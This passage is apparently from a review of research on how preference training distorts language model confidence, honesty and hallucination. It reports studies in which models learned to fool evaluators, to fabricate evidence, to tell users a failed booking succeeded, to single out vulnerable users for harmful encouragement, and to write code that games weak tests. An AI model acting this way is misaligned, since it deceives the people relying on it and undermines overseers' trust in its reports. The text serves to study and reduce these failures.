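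ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, preferred the high-confidence copy of the better answer 97% of the time, which is reasonable. But it also preferred the high-confidence copy of the worse answer 87% of the time, when it should have preferred the low-confidence one. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse answer a high one, ArmoRM chose the worse answer in 59% of pairs, compared with only 8% when neither had a score. All 15 models in the experiment, including a few DPO models serving as reward models, favoured high confidence scores to some degree.

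The size of the effect depended heavily on the instruction. When the researchers removed it and kept only the added scores, ArmoRM preferred the confident copy of the worse answer just 53% of the time, and the swapped scores made it choose the worse answer in 11% of pairs. One model came to favour low scores. Preference data rarely includes requests for a confidence score, so reward models have had little chance to learn what the scores should mean.

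To see how this bias affects a policy, Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO on 20,480 prompts. They left the prompts unchanged in one version and added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts in another. They tested both models on six data sets, ranging from school maths to professional exams, with and without written reasoning, which gave 24 comparisons for each training method. The table shows the averages, including those for two corrections, PPO-M and PPO-C.

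| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.7% | 37.8 |
| Ordinary PPO | 59.4% | 36.2 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 59.2% | 38.8 |
| PPO-M | 59.9% | 30.7 |
| PPO-C | 59.7% | 29.8 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but their detailed results are mixed. Models trained with PPO had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the fine-tuned starting model in 11 of the 24 comparisons and a lower one in 13. When the training prompts asked for confidence, so that the stated number could directly affect the reward, the ECE was higher in 15. On an object-counting task, the Llama model trained this way got half of its direct answers right, with an ECE of 49.7 points and an AUC of 50%, the same result as a model that rated its confidence 10 out of 10 after every answer.

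Average stated confidence, calculated by adding accuracy to ECE, was already about 94% before PPO, so it had little room to rise. It was 96% after ordinary PPO and 98% after PPO with requests for confidence. Yet the starting models got little more than half of the questions right.

### Two corrections: PPO-M and PPO-C

PPO-M changes the reward model. Leng and colleagues took existing preference pairs, gave every answer both a high and a low confidence score, and fine-tuned the reward model with this loss:

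−log σ(r(winner, high) − r(winner, low)) − log σ(r(loser, low) − r(loser, high))

The first term trains the reward model to score winning answers higher when they come with high confidence, and the second trains it to score losing answers higher when they come with low confidence. The Llama reward model favoured the high-confidence copy of a losing answer in 94% of cases before this training and 38% after. Ordinary PPO then uses the corrected reward model.

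PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the confidence statement from an answer, obtains a score r̂ for what remains, and compares this with a running average r̄ of recent scores. The policy receives

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and w sets the strength of the adjustment. At w = 2, the value in the main experiments, the formula simplifies to r = r̄ + 2s(r̂ − r̄), so the stated confidence works like a stake in a bet. Say the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns a reward of 3 with full confidence and 1 with none. An answer that scores 0 earns −1 with full confidence and 1 with none.

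PPO-C had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in all 24 comparisons, and PPO-M did in 23. One of the largest improvements was on commonsense questions without written reasoning, where PPO-C reduced the Llama model's ECE from 17.3 points to 4.6. On school maths without written reasoning, however, the same model got only about a tenth of the answers right and its ECE was still 80 points. Scores on two tests of general chat quality stayed close to those of ordinary PPO, although a larger w improved calibration but slightly lowered quality.

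Leng and colleagues also adapted the PPO-M loss to DPO. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this lowered a Mistral model's ECE from 29 points to 10 when it answered directly. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data accounted for 8 of those 19 points.

Neither correction makes stating an honest confidence level the best strategy. Both rely on judgments from the reward model or raters instead of checking whether the answer is correct, so a convincing wrong answer can still receive a higher reward when the model states higher confidence. Under PPO-C, the reward is also linear in the stated confidence, s, so a policy that expects an answer to score above average does best to state 10, even if its real chance of being right is 70%. Rewards based on scoring rules, covered in the discussion of guessing, are designed to remove that incentive.

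### Models give more credit to their own answers

The confidence percentage a model states also depends on how someone asks for it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with one of its four answer options and asked how likely that option was to be right. They presented the option either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They tested all four options for each question, so three of the four "replies" were wrong and the model had not chosen any of them.

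Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. The average difference was 18 points when they gave a percentage and 27 when they chose from a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points. Since only one of the four options can be right, confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, it added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

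Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. They suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it, because it would otherwise have given a different one. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making the model more confident in whatever the user proposed. The wording of the two prompts differed slightly ("your answer" in one, "the answer" in the other), so the position of the answer may not explain the whole gap. Still, the finding suggests that users can get a more realistic percentage by pasting the answer into a user message before asking about it.

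Pretrained models also did badly when asked for percentages, with an average ECE of 39 points, compared with 61 for the post-trained models in chat format. Both figures are high partly because most of the options were wrong. But the pretrained models' token probabilities were off by only about 6 points in the earlier test, so even before post-training, a model with well-calibrated probabilities can write poorly calibrated percentages. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Xiong and others, suggest this may be because models imitate how people express certainty in writing.

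### Readers take a plain answer as a sure one

Most chatbot answers contain neither a percentage nor a phrase such as "I'm certain". *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) tested nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models from 2023 on 284 MMLU questions. When the prompt didn't ask for any indication of certainty, only about 5% of the answers included one. Across the prompts that asked for confidence, reasoning or both, 20% of answers contained a confident phrase and 14% a hedge. On average, 47% of the confident answers were wrong. The hedged answers were wrong 68% of the time, so the wording gave some indication of whether an answer was correct. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, so the 47% figure is out of date.

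The experiments on readers have held up better. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people about the capitals of obscure countries and showed them only the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time and looked up the answer about 90% of the time after a hedge. They also relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, so a model can sound certain just by leaving out hedges.

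Further groups of 25 participants played 50 rounds with feedback, gaining a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. When the AI was always confident in right answers and hedged wrong ones, participants made the correct choice 97% of the time. In another group, five of the first 20 answers were confident and wrong. Participants relied on those answers 73% of the time, and they made the correct choice in only 86% of the later rounds, even though the AI's confidence then matched its accuracy. A group that saw five needless hedges instead recovered to 98%. The samples were small and all the participants were in the United States, but the results suggest that people forgive excessive caution more readily than false confidence.

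### How much of the blame belongs to preference data?

The evidence that preference data contributes to false certainty is strongest for tone. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF. Only the RLHF version used more confident phrases than hedges. The researchers then examined several public preference collections and a reward model trained on them. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters had chosen and 5.02% of those they had rejected. Confident phrases were also slightly rarer in the chosen texts, at 2.72% against 2.95%. Raters tended to choose plain answers over hedged ones, but apparently had no special liking for confident phrases.

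The reward model penalised hedges far more heavily than the slight imbalance in the data would suggest. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged openings would mean that plain ones win 99.7% of comparisons. However, the model scored these openings with no answer attached, and reward models learn from complete answers, so the scores may exaggerate the bias.

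Raters may also have rejected hedged answers because the answers were worse. In the test of nine models, hedged answers were wrong more often. Fein and colleagues provide better evidence of bias, because they measured an average penalty of 22.6 points when only the hedge changed.

Preference training seems to make less difference to the confidence that models state as percentages. The changes after PPO were modest, and in Leng and colleagues' results, two public DPO models had a higher ECE than their fine-tuned starting points in only 8 of 24 cases. Much of the inflation was already present before preference training.

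Preference optimisation contributes to overconfident token probabilities, at least in the Mistral family, but it isn't clear that biased preferences are responsible, since maximising even a fair reward pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1. No experiment so far has measured how much of the overconfidence comes from each cause. Better preference data would probably help most with restoring hedges where they are warranted, and less with the confidence percentages that models state. It can't by itself stop reward maximisation from sharpening token probabilities.

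## Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

If a model invents a `kill --graceful` option and cites release notes for it, a rater who looks them up will reject the answer, but one who doesn't may well prefer it to a correct answer that cites nothing. Invented evidence therefore earns as much reward as real evidence when nobody checks it.

The exact solution for RLHF shows how this could affect a model. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are right. Half of the right answers come with a convincing argument, but only 30% of the wrong ones do, because it is easier to argue for something true. A convincing argument earns one point of reward, and β is 0.5. The table compares raters who can't check the answers with raters who can and who give another point for a right answer.

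| | Before training | Raters can't check | Raters can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 50% | 59% | 91% |
| Share of wrong answers that are convincing | 30% | 76% | 76% |
| Share of all answers that are wrong and convincing | 15% | 31% | 7% |

When raters can't check answers, the model becomes slightly more accurate, but the share of answers that are both wrong and convincing doubles. When raters can check, few wrong answers remain, but 76% of them are still convincing, because wrong answers also get the point for a good argument. Training can therefore make a model more accurate while making its mistakes harder to spot, and an experiment that measures only accuracy won't detect the second effect.

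The calculation assumes that arguments the reward model scores highly also convince people, which isn't certain. A policy might learn tricks that raise its score but that any human reader would notice at once, and the developers would then reject the result. Only a test with human judges can show whether the policy's arguments also convince people.

### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The first used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The researchers cut each question's four options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. A model based on Llama 2 7B had to choose one and argue for it. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A model based on DeepSeek-Coder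 7B had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test.

The researchers trained both models with PPO, using a proxy for human approval as the reward. On QuALITY they tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments. The general one was trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

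For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward is technically verifiable, but weak. It correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

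Thirty-five freelancers with experience of reading and question-answering, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers to the reading questions. They had three minutes for each question and could see the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each one, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after PPO.

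In the results table, approval is the share of answers that evaluators thought were probably correct. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
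| QuALITY, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so the extra approval went mostly to answers that hadn't improved. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

The evaluators' extra errors don't seem to come from carelessness. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after it. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors on the trained model's answers. The programming result is statistically the weakest, because it comes from ten people and only just passes the usual significance threshold (p = 0.049).

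Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for true correctness. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than with approval-like rewards. On QuALITY, the models' arguments became unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the approval-like rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

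### How the wrong answers became convincing

Before PPO, the QuALITY model already invented evidence, but evaluators often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. The model also sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. After PPO, it stuck to one option and invented evidence that supported it. When asked about redirecting funds to open-access journals, it backed the wrong option with quoted passages full of dollar figures for several national economies, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. One evaluator agreed with the answer because of the "statement and statistics".

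Other arguments relied on real but selective quotations. These were hard to catch even for evaluators who looked up the passage, because the quoted words were there. The model's errors about cause and effect were also subtler than the starting model's, which had been obvious.

After training, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators found the logic harder to follow and relied instead on tests, which the programs were good at passing. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its clear structure let the evaluator find the mistake quickly. The trained model also avoided code that might crash on unusual inputs, which was one of the first things evaluators looked for.

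Wen and colleagues trained an automatic detector, a small classifier called a probe, on the models' internal activations. It did little better than chance, although similar probes had almost perfectly recognised a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### What the reward model couldn't see

Wen and colleagues said their result emerged from standard practice, unlike earlier experiments that set out to make models mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). They reran the experiment's code, intending to build on it, and found that each trained QuALITY model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The model already chose B 88.5% of the time before PPO.

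The code cut every story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues showed GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument.

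In most cases, then, neither the policy nor the reward model could tell which answer was right, but training could still favour arguments that sounded right. This is an extreme version of the rater who can't check the answers, and Chandna and colleagues consider it a major bug. They argue that developers would normally make sure both models had the information they needed.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model and made three changes:

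- Both the policy and the reward model received the full story.
- Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts, replaced Llama 2 7B.
- New prompts had the policy reason before answering and gave the reward model explicit instructions for judging the answer and its quotations.

Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. Higher reward now went with more correct answers, the reverse of the original finding.

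They also tested the new model and prompts while still shortening the story for the policy and hiding it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They had taken that fall as a sign of reward hacking in the original code.

This last result is hard to reconcile with the critique's claim that the reward hacking was due entirely to the missing text. In this version the text was still missing, but the hacking, as Chandna and colleagues defined it, had disappeared. The change of model or of prompts must also have mattered, and they didn't have the computing budget to find out which. Their definition is also narrow, because if the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, the proxy has still gone up without the true reward.

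Chandna and colleagues have less to say about programming in their critique. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They didn't rerun the training, and in the version they posted in December 2025 they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

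### The reply, and what survives

That version included a reply from Wen's team, who stood by their main claim. They said the reward models' flaws were deliberate, because people with little time can't read a long article to check every answer, and a reward model without the article imitates this realistic form of weak supervision. They had never prompted the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception, so they considered the effect on human evaluators unintended. They also pointed out that common reinforcement-learning software cuts off long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. But they accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that others might draw the line elsewhere.

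The comparison with hurried human raters is partly reasonable. Real raters do skip the reading, and people overlook errors in assertive answers even when told to check. But a hurried rater can still look up one quotation, which would make inventing quotations risky, whereas these reward models couldn't check anything because they didn't have the story. The earlier experiments that Wen's team cited as precedents also hid the text from judges, but gave them other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations. The original paper didn't mention that the reward models lacked the story, so its readers had no reason to think the set-up was a special case.

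The reply doesn't address how little of the story the policy received. A weak judge is a realistic problem, but a policy that can't read the document it is asked about is a different one, and it can't earn a higher reward by answering more accurately. Even so, the run that rewarded true correctness did improve correctness. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could learn something about choosing the right option, and the information missing from the reward model's input probably did more harm than the text missing from the policy's.

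The claim that ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people to this extent doesn't hold, at least for QuALITY. But the results from the human evaluators are still valid evidence. The evaluators had the passage and were trying to find the truth, yet they approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained. When neither the policy nor the reward model can tell what is true, training on approval can produce arguments that also persuade people.

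In Chandna and colleagues' corrected version, 28% of answers were still wrong. They ran no human study, so nobody knows how convincing those answers were. If people had approved them at the same 70.2% rate as in the original experiment, approved wrong answers would make up about 20% of all answers, compared with about 22% before training and 35% after it in that experiment. Users would meet slightly fewer convincing mistakes than before training, but each mistake would be harder to catch.

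The programming result is stronger evidence, even with only ten evaluators, because the reward could distinguish at least some correct programs from incorrect ones. It also suggests that replacing raters with automatic checks doesn't remove the problem. If the checks cover only what a hurried person would test, the policy can learn to pass them and still fail on other cases.

### Satisfied customers who bought the wrong television

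Another test with human judges concerns advice whose quality becomes clear only later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop in which a customer wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The customer sees three products but not their features, and has to ask a chatbot that has the full list. A judge who rates the conversation immediately can't tell whether the television really has 8K, so a cheerful false claim earns a good rating.

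The researchers trained one version of Llama 3 8B with DPO on immediate ratings and another on ratings made with hindsight. In both cases, Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and the judge during training. For the hindsight ratings, the customer decided what to buy and then learned whether the product met the requirement, before the judge compared the conversations. A false claim can raise the customer's hopes, but it no longer helps the chatbot's rating because it can't change whether the product meets the requirement.

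Then 200 people each used one of the two chatbots. They rated it right after deciding what, if anything, to buy, and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The utility score is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and at most 1 for a suitable product, with a lower score if a cheaper suitable one was available.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
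|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings hardly differed between the two chatbots, even though customers of the first would have done better on average to buy nothing. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction also did not correlate significantly with how well their purchases turned out.

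The human study compared the two trained models only with each other, so the evidence that training on immediate ratings made things worse comes from the simulation, where satisfaction rose and utility fell as training went on. The shop also makes false claims unusually profitable, because customers can't see the features or consult anyone else. On TrustLLM, a broader set of tests, the same kind of training lowered the average hallucination score only from 0.44 to 0.43 (higher is better), while hindsight training raised it to 0.50.

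*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up by Liang, Hu and colleagues, tested what the models claimed about products in 3,600 shopping scenarios. The cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed about it. When the product lacked the feature, Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training on immediate satisfaction and 67.9% after. When no information was listed, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

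The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and used its token probabilities to measure which answers it represented as true. Those answers stayed largely accurate, while its claims to customers became much less dependent on them. This measure is rough because post-training can distort token probabilities, but the gap is too wide for confusion about the facts to be a likely explanation.

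The same training increased paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. An AI judge found 57.8% more of it in the shop, but only 7.9% more on a broad set of advice tasks and 4.1% more on political questions. Two human studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants, checked the judge on paltering and three other kinds of empty or misleading language. The judge agreed with the human majority 70–90% of the time, although people agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. The large effects are therefore well established only in situations like those the models were trained on.

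### When the user gives the reward

Paid raters usually judge conversations between other people and a model. Developers can also use feedback from the model's users, such as thumbs-up clicks. This feedback costs nothing and reflects what customers like, but users have more reasons than paid raters to reward the wrong thing. They may want agreement, and they often rate an answer before they know how it turned out.

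In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on ratings from simulated users. They used an iterated version of KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users reacted badly when the model mentioned the error. After a few rounds of training, the model told them that the booking had succeeded, asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

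In another experiment, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful plans such as taking drugs. Some users approved of answers that encouraged them, while the rest approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% approved of encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details in how they described themselves. It encouraged their plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model normally has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on raters in general.

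This kind of targeting is hard to detect. After training in which 2% of users were exploitable, the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before. Mixing ordinary safety data into training improved some models' scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it could also lead the model to replace one harmful behaviour with another. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming false successes, which are easy to recognise. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter often missed.

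All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad answers. The paper cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people would respond in similar ways. Carroll, one of the paper's two lead authors, later co-wrote the critique of that study. Chandna and colleagues still consider the underlying risk real, and say that training on user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial systems.

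### A reward for changing someone's mind

Training on approval rewards persuasion only indirectly. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model directly for how much it changed a listener's belief. They used records of criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model played the prosecutor, and another model, Qwen3.5 35B, played a juror. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify any claim with no basis in it.

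The prosecutor made three arguments, and after each one the juror reported a probability of conviction. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability and μ₃ the probability after the third argument. Neutral jurors started at 0.5 and stubborn ones at 0.1. Whether the accused was guilty made no difference to the reward.

Before training, the prosecutor invented about one claim per trial when it faced a stubborn juror. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it invented more than six. The average change in the juror's belief, which could be at most 0.9, rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. After training, almost every trial with a stubborn juror contained at least one invented claim, compared with 73% of trials after training with a neutral juror.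 The models also invented more claims when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, two settings they hadn't trained on.

Wei and colleagues compared the juror's final belief with the prosecutor's strategies across 8,800 trials, controlling for differences between cases, models and prompts. Misrepresentation, pressuring the juror to change belief, and giving false information were among the strategies most strongly linked with success, but so was logical argument. The reward gave the prosecutor no incentive to choose honest strategies over dishonest ones.

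The researchers also asked the models whether the evidence supported their invented claims. Later in training, the inventions became easier to recognise, but the models became worse at recognising them. They did even worse when answering as the prosecutor. Some of the inventions therefore look more like ordinary errors than deliberate deception. Extra training taught the models to spot invented claims almost perfectly, but they still used about as many dishonest or coercive strategies as before.

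The most effective remedy was to penalise unacceptable strategies in the reward. Wei and colleagues gave the models a list of acceptable and unacceptable strategies, then had an AI auditor check each trial and subtract 0.3 from the reward for every unacceptable strategy it found. This reduced unacceptable strategies per trial by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger one. The reductions reached 72.1% and 60.5% when the models had first learned from about 600 honest trials written by GPT-5.4 mini. Without the penalty, the list and the honest examples helped at first, but most of the benefit disappeared once training rewarded only belief change.

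Honesty made the prosecutor somewhat less persuasive. With the list and the penalty, the change in the juror's belief grew by only about a quarter, although the honest examples reduced this loss. The penalty also worked better against coercion than against false or distorted claims, possibly because it applies once for each kind of strategy rather than for each claim. A prosecutor who has already invented one piece of evidence gets no further penalty for inventing five more, and even the first is worth inventing if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3.

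Qwen3.5 35B served as both juror and auditor, so the models may partly have learned to avoid what this auditor notices. No people took part. The experiment shows that when models are rewarded for changing beliefs, inventing evidence increases their reward, and even small models learn to do it quickly. It can't show how often ordinary preference training has the same result. A rater who compares two answers to a factual question doesn't start with a verdict for the model to overturn, and can reward the answer that turns out to be true. The incentive becomes similar only where the rater can't find out which answer is true.

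## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

A model that lacks an answer can abstain by saying "I don't know", but it often guesses instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

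Models can learn to guess even if nobody finds the guesses convincing. Kalai and colleagues trace errors such as false dates to pretraining. They argue that these errors persist through later training because a guess can earn a point there and an honest "I don't know" can't.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

A base model would make false statements even if every sentence in its training text were true. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Einstein's may appear in the training text many times, and somebody else's only once, in an obituary.

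Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once. A statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing then implies that about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the model has never read and so can't know. The model could abstain, but pretraining teaches it to imitate the text, and text that mentions a birthday usually gives the date. A model that imitates this faithfully will also give a date and will be wrong about 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model's error rate on facts like these birthdays is at least the share that appear only once in the training text, apart from small correction terms.

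The birthday result is a special case of a link between writing true statements and recognising them. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and use the language model to sort them. It counts a statement as true if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − V/E − δ

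V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model is at that threshold. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The inequality holds because a model that classifies a false statement as true has given it a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write that statement. Pretraining keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

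Missing knowledge isn't the only source of errors. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the word contains all the information needed. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Base models also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

Even so, a finished chatbot need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else. It would imitate ordinary text poorly, because "I don't know" is much rarer there, but post-training doesn't have to keep a model close to ordinary text.

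### Why later training keeps the guesses

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and answering "I don't know" scores nothing. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when it is uncertain.

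Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI grader score chat answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions may lead the grader to score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Benchmark scores influence training because developers use them to choose between methods and versions of a model. Verifiable rewards usually follow the same scoring rule, and they train the model directly. Even when a model can't know someone's birthday because it has never read about them, training can teach it that naming a date sometimes earns a point.

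Preference comparisons may penalise abstention even more. Hosking's crowdworkers marked answers down more for refusing a reasonable request than for getting facts wrong. If raters regularly prefer a guess they can't check to "I don't know", the reward model will score even a wrong guess above an abstention. Yet Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which RLHF and DPO reduced hallucinations such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can often recognise those errors, but they usually can't tell that a birthday is wrong.

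The argument about incentives is mathematically sound, but the evidence that benchmarks cause the guessing is indirect. Kalai and colleagues surveyed existing tests; they did not train one model under the usual scoring and another under different scoring. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for a general audience, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, so developers can make progress while the usual tests remain in use. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the summary of a talk by Kalai's co-author Vempala (2025), goes further than the paper's main claim and says that post-training makes the problem worse. Testing that would require comparing models before and after post-training.

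### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for errors and telling the model how many. Each question would come with a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

from answering. Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t.

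At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, as in the usual scoring, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

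Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalised wrong answers. Earlier hallucination tests did too, but most left the penalty out of the instructions. Without that information, a model can't adjust its caution to the penalty, and the best-scoring model will be whichever one happens to suit the hidden confidence threshold. When the instructions state the threshold, the best strategy is to answer if the chance of being right exceeds it. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

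They also want the penalty added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, because a separate hallucination test would leave the incentive to guess in all the others. The proposal depends on benchmark operators agreeing to change their scoring, which may be harder than working out the mathematics. The penalty also fits short factual questions better than open-ended ones. A biography may contain forty true statements and one false one, and a single mark of right, wrong or "I don't know" doesn't describe it well.

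A model also needs a roughly accurate estimate of its chance of being right. If it estimates 80% when the true chance is 50%, it will answer at t = 0.75 and lose a point on average. A penalty used only in testing would expose this error, while one used in training would also encourage the model to correct it.

### What happens when every training question has an answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how often models abstained before and after training on verifiable rewards. They used PPO to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The reward came from checking the final answer, so no preference data affected the result.

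Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. In ordinary training all the problems had solutions, so replying "I don't know" never earned a reward. On UMWP, a set of word problems that people had checked and found unanswerable, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct abstained on 30% of the problems before training and 8% after. Abstention also fell in the other three models and on two further sets of unanswerable questions.

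To teach models to abstain, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini make solvable problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number or making a condition contradictory. One original problem asked how many words a pupil needs for a speech of 30 to 45 minutes at 150 words a minute, which can't be answered without both the length and the speaking rate. They replaced 10% of the training problems with such variants and rewarded "I don't know" on those, while rewarding only correct answers on solvable problems.

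The table's first two columns of figures show how often each model abstained on unanswerable problems, first after ordinary training and then after training with the 10% mixture. The last column shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of solvable problems.

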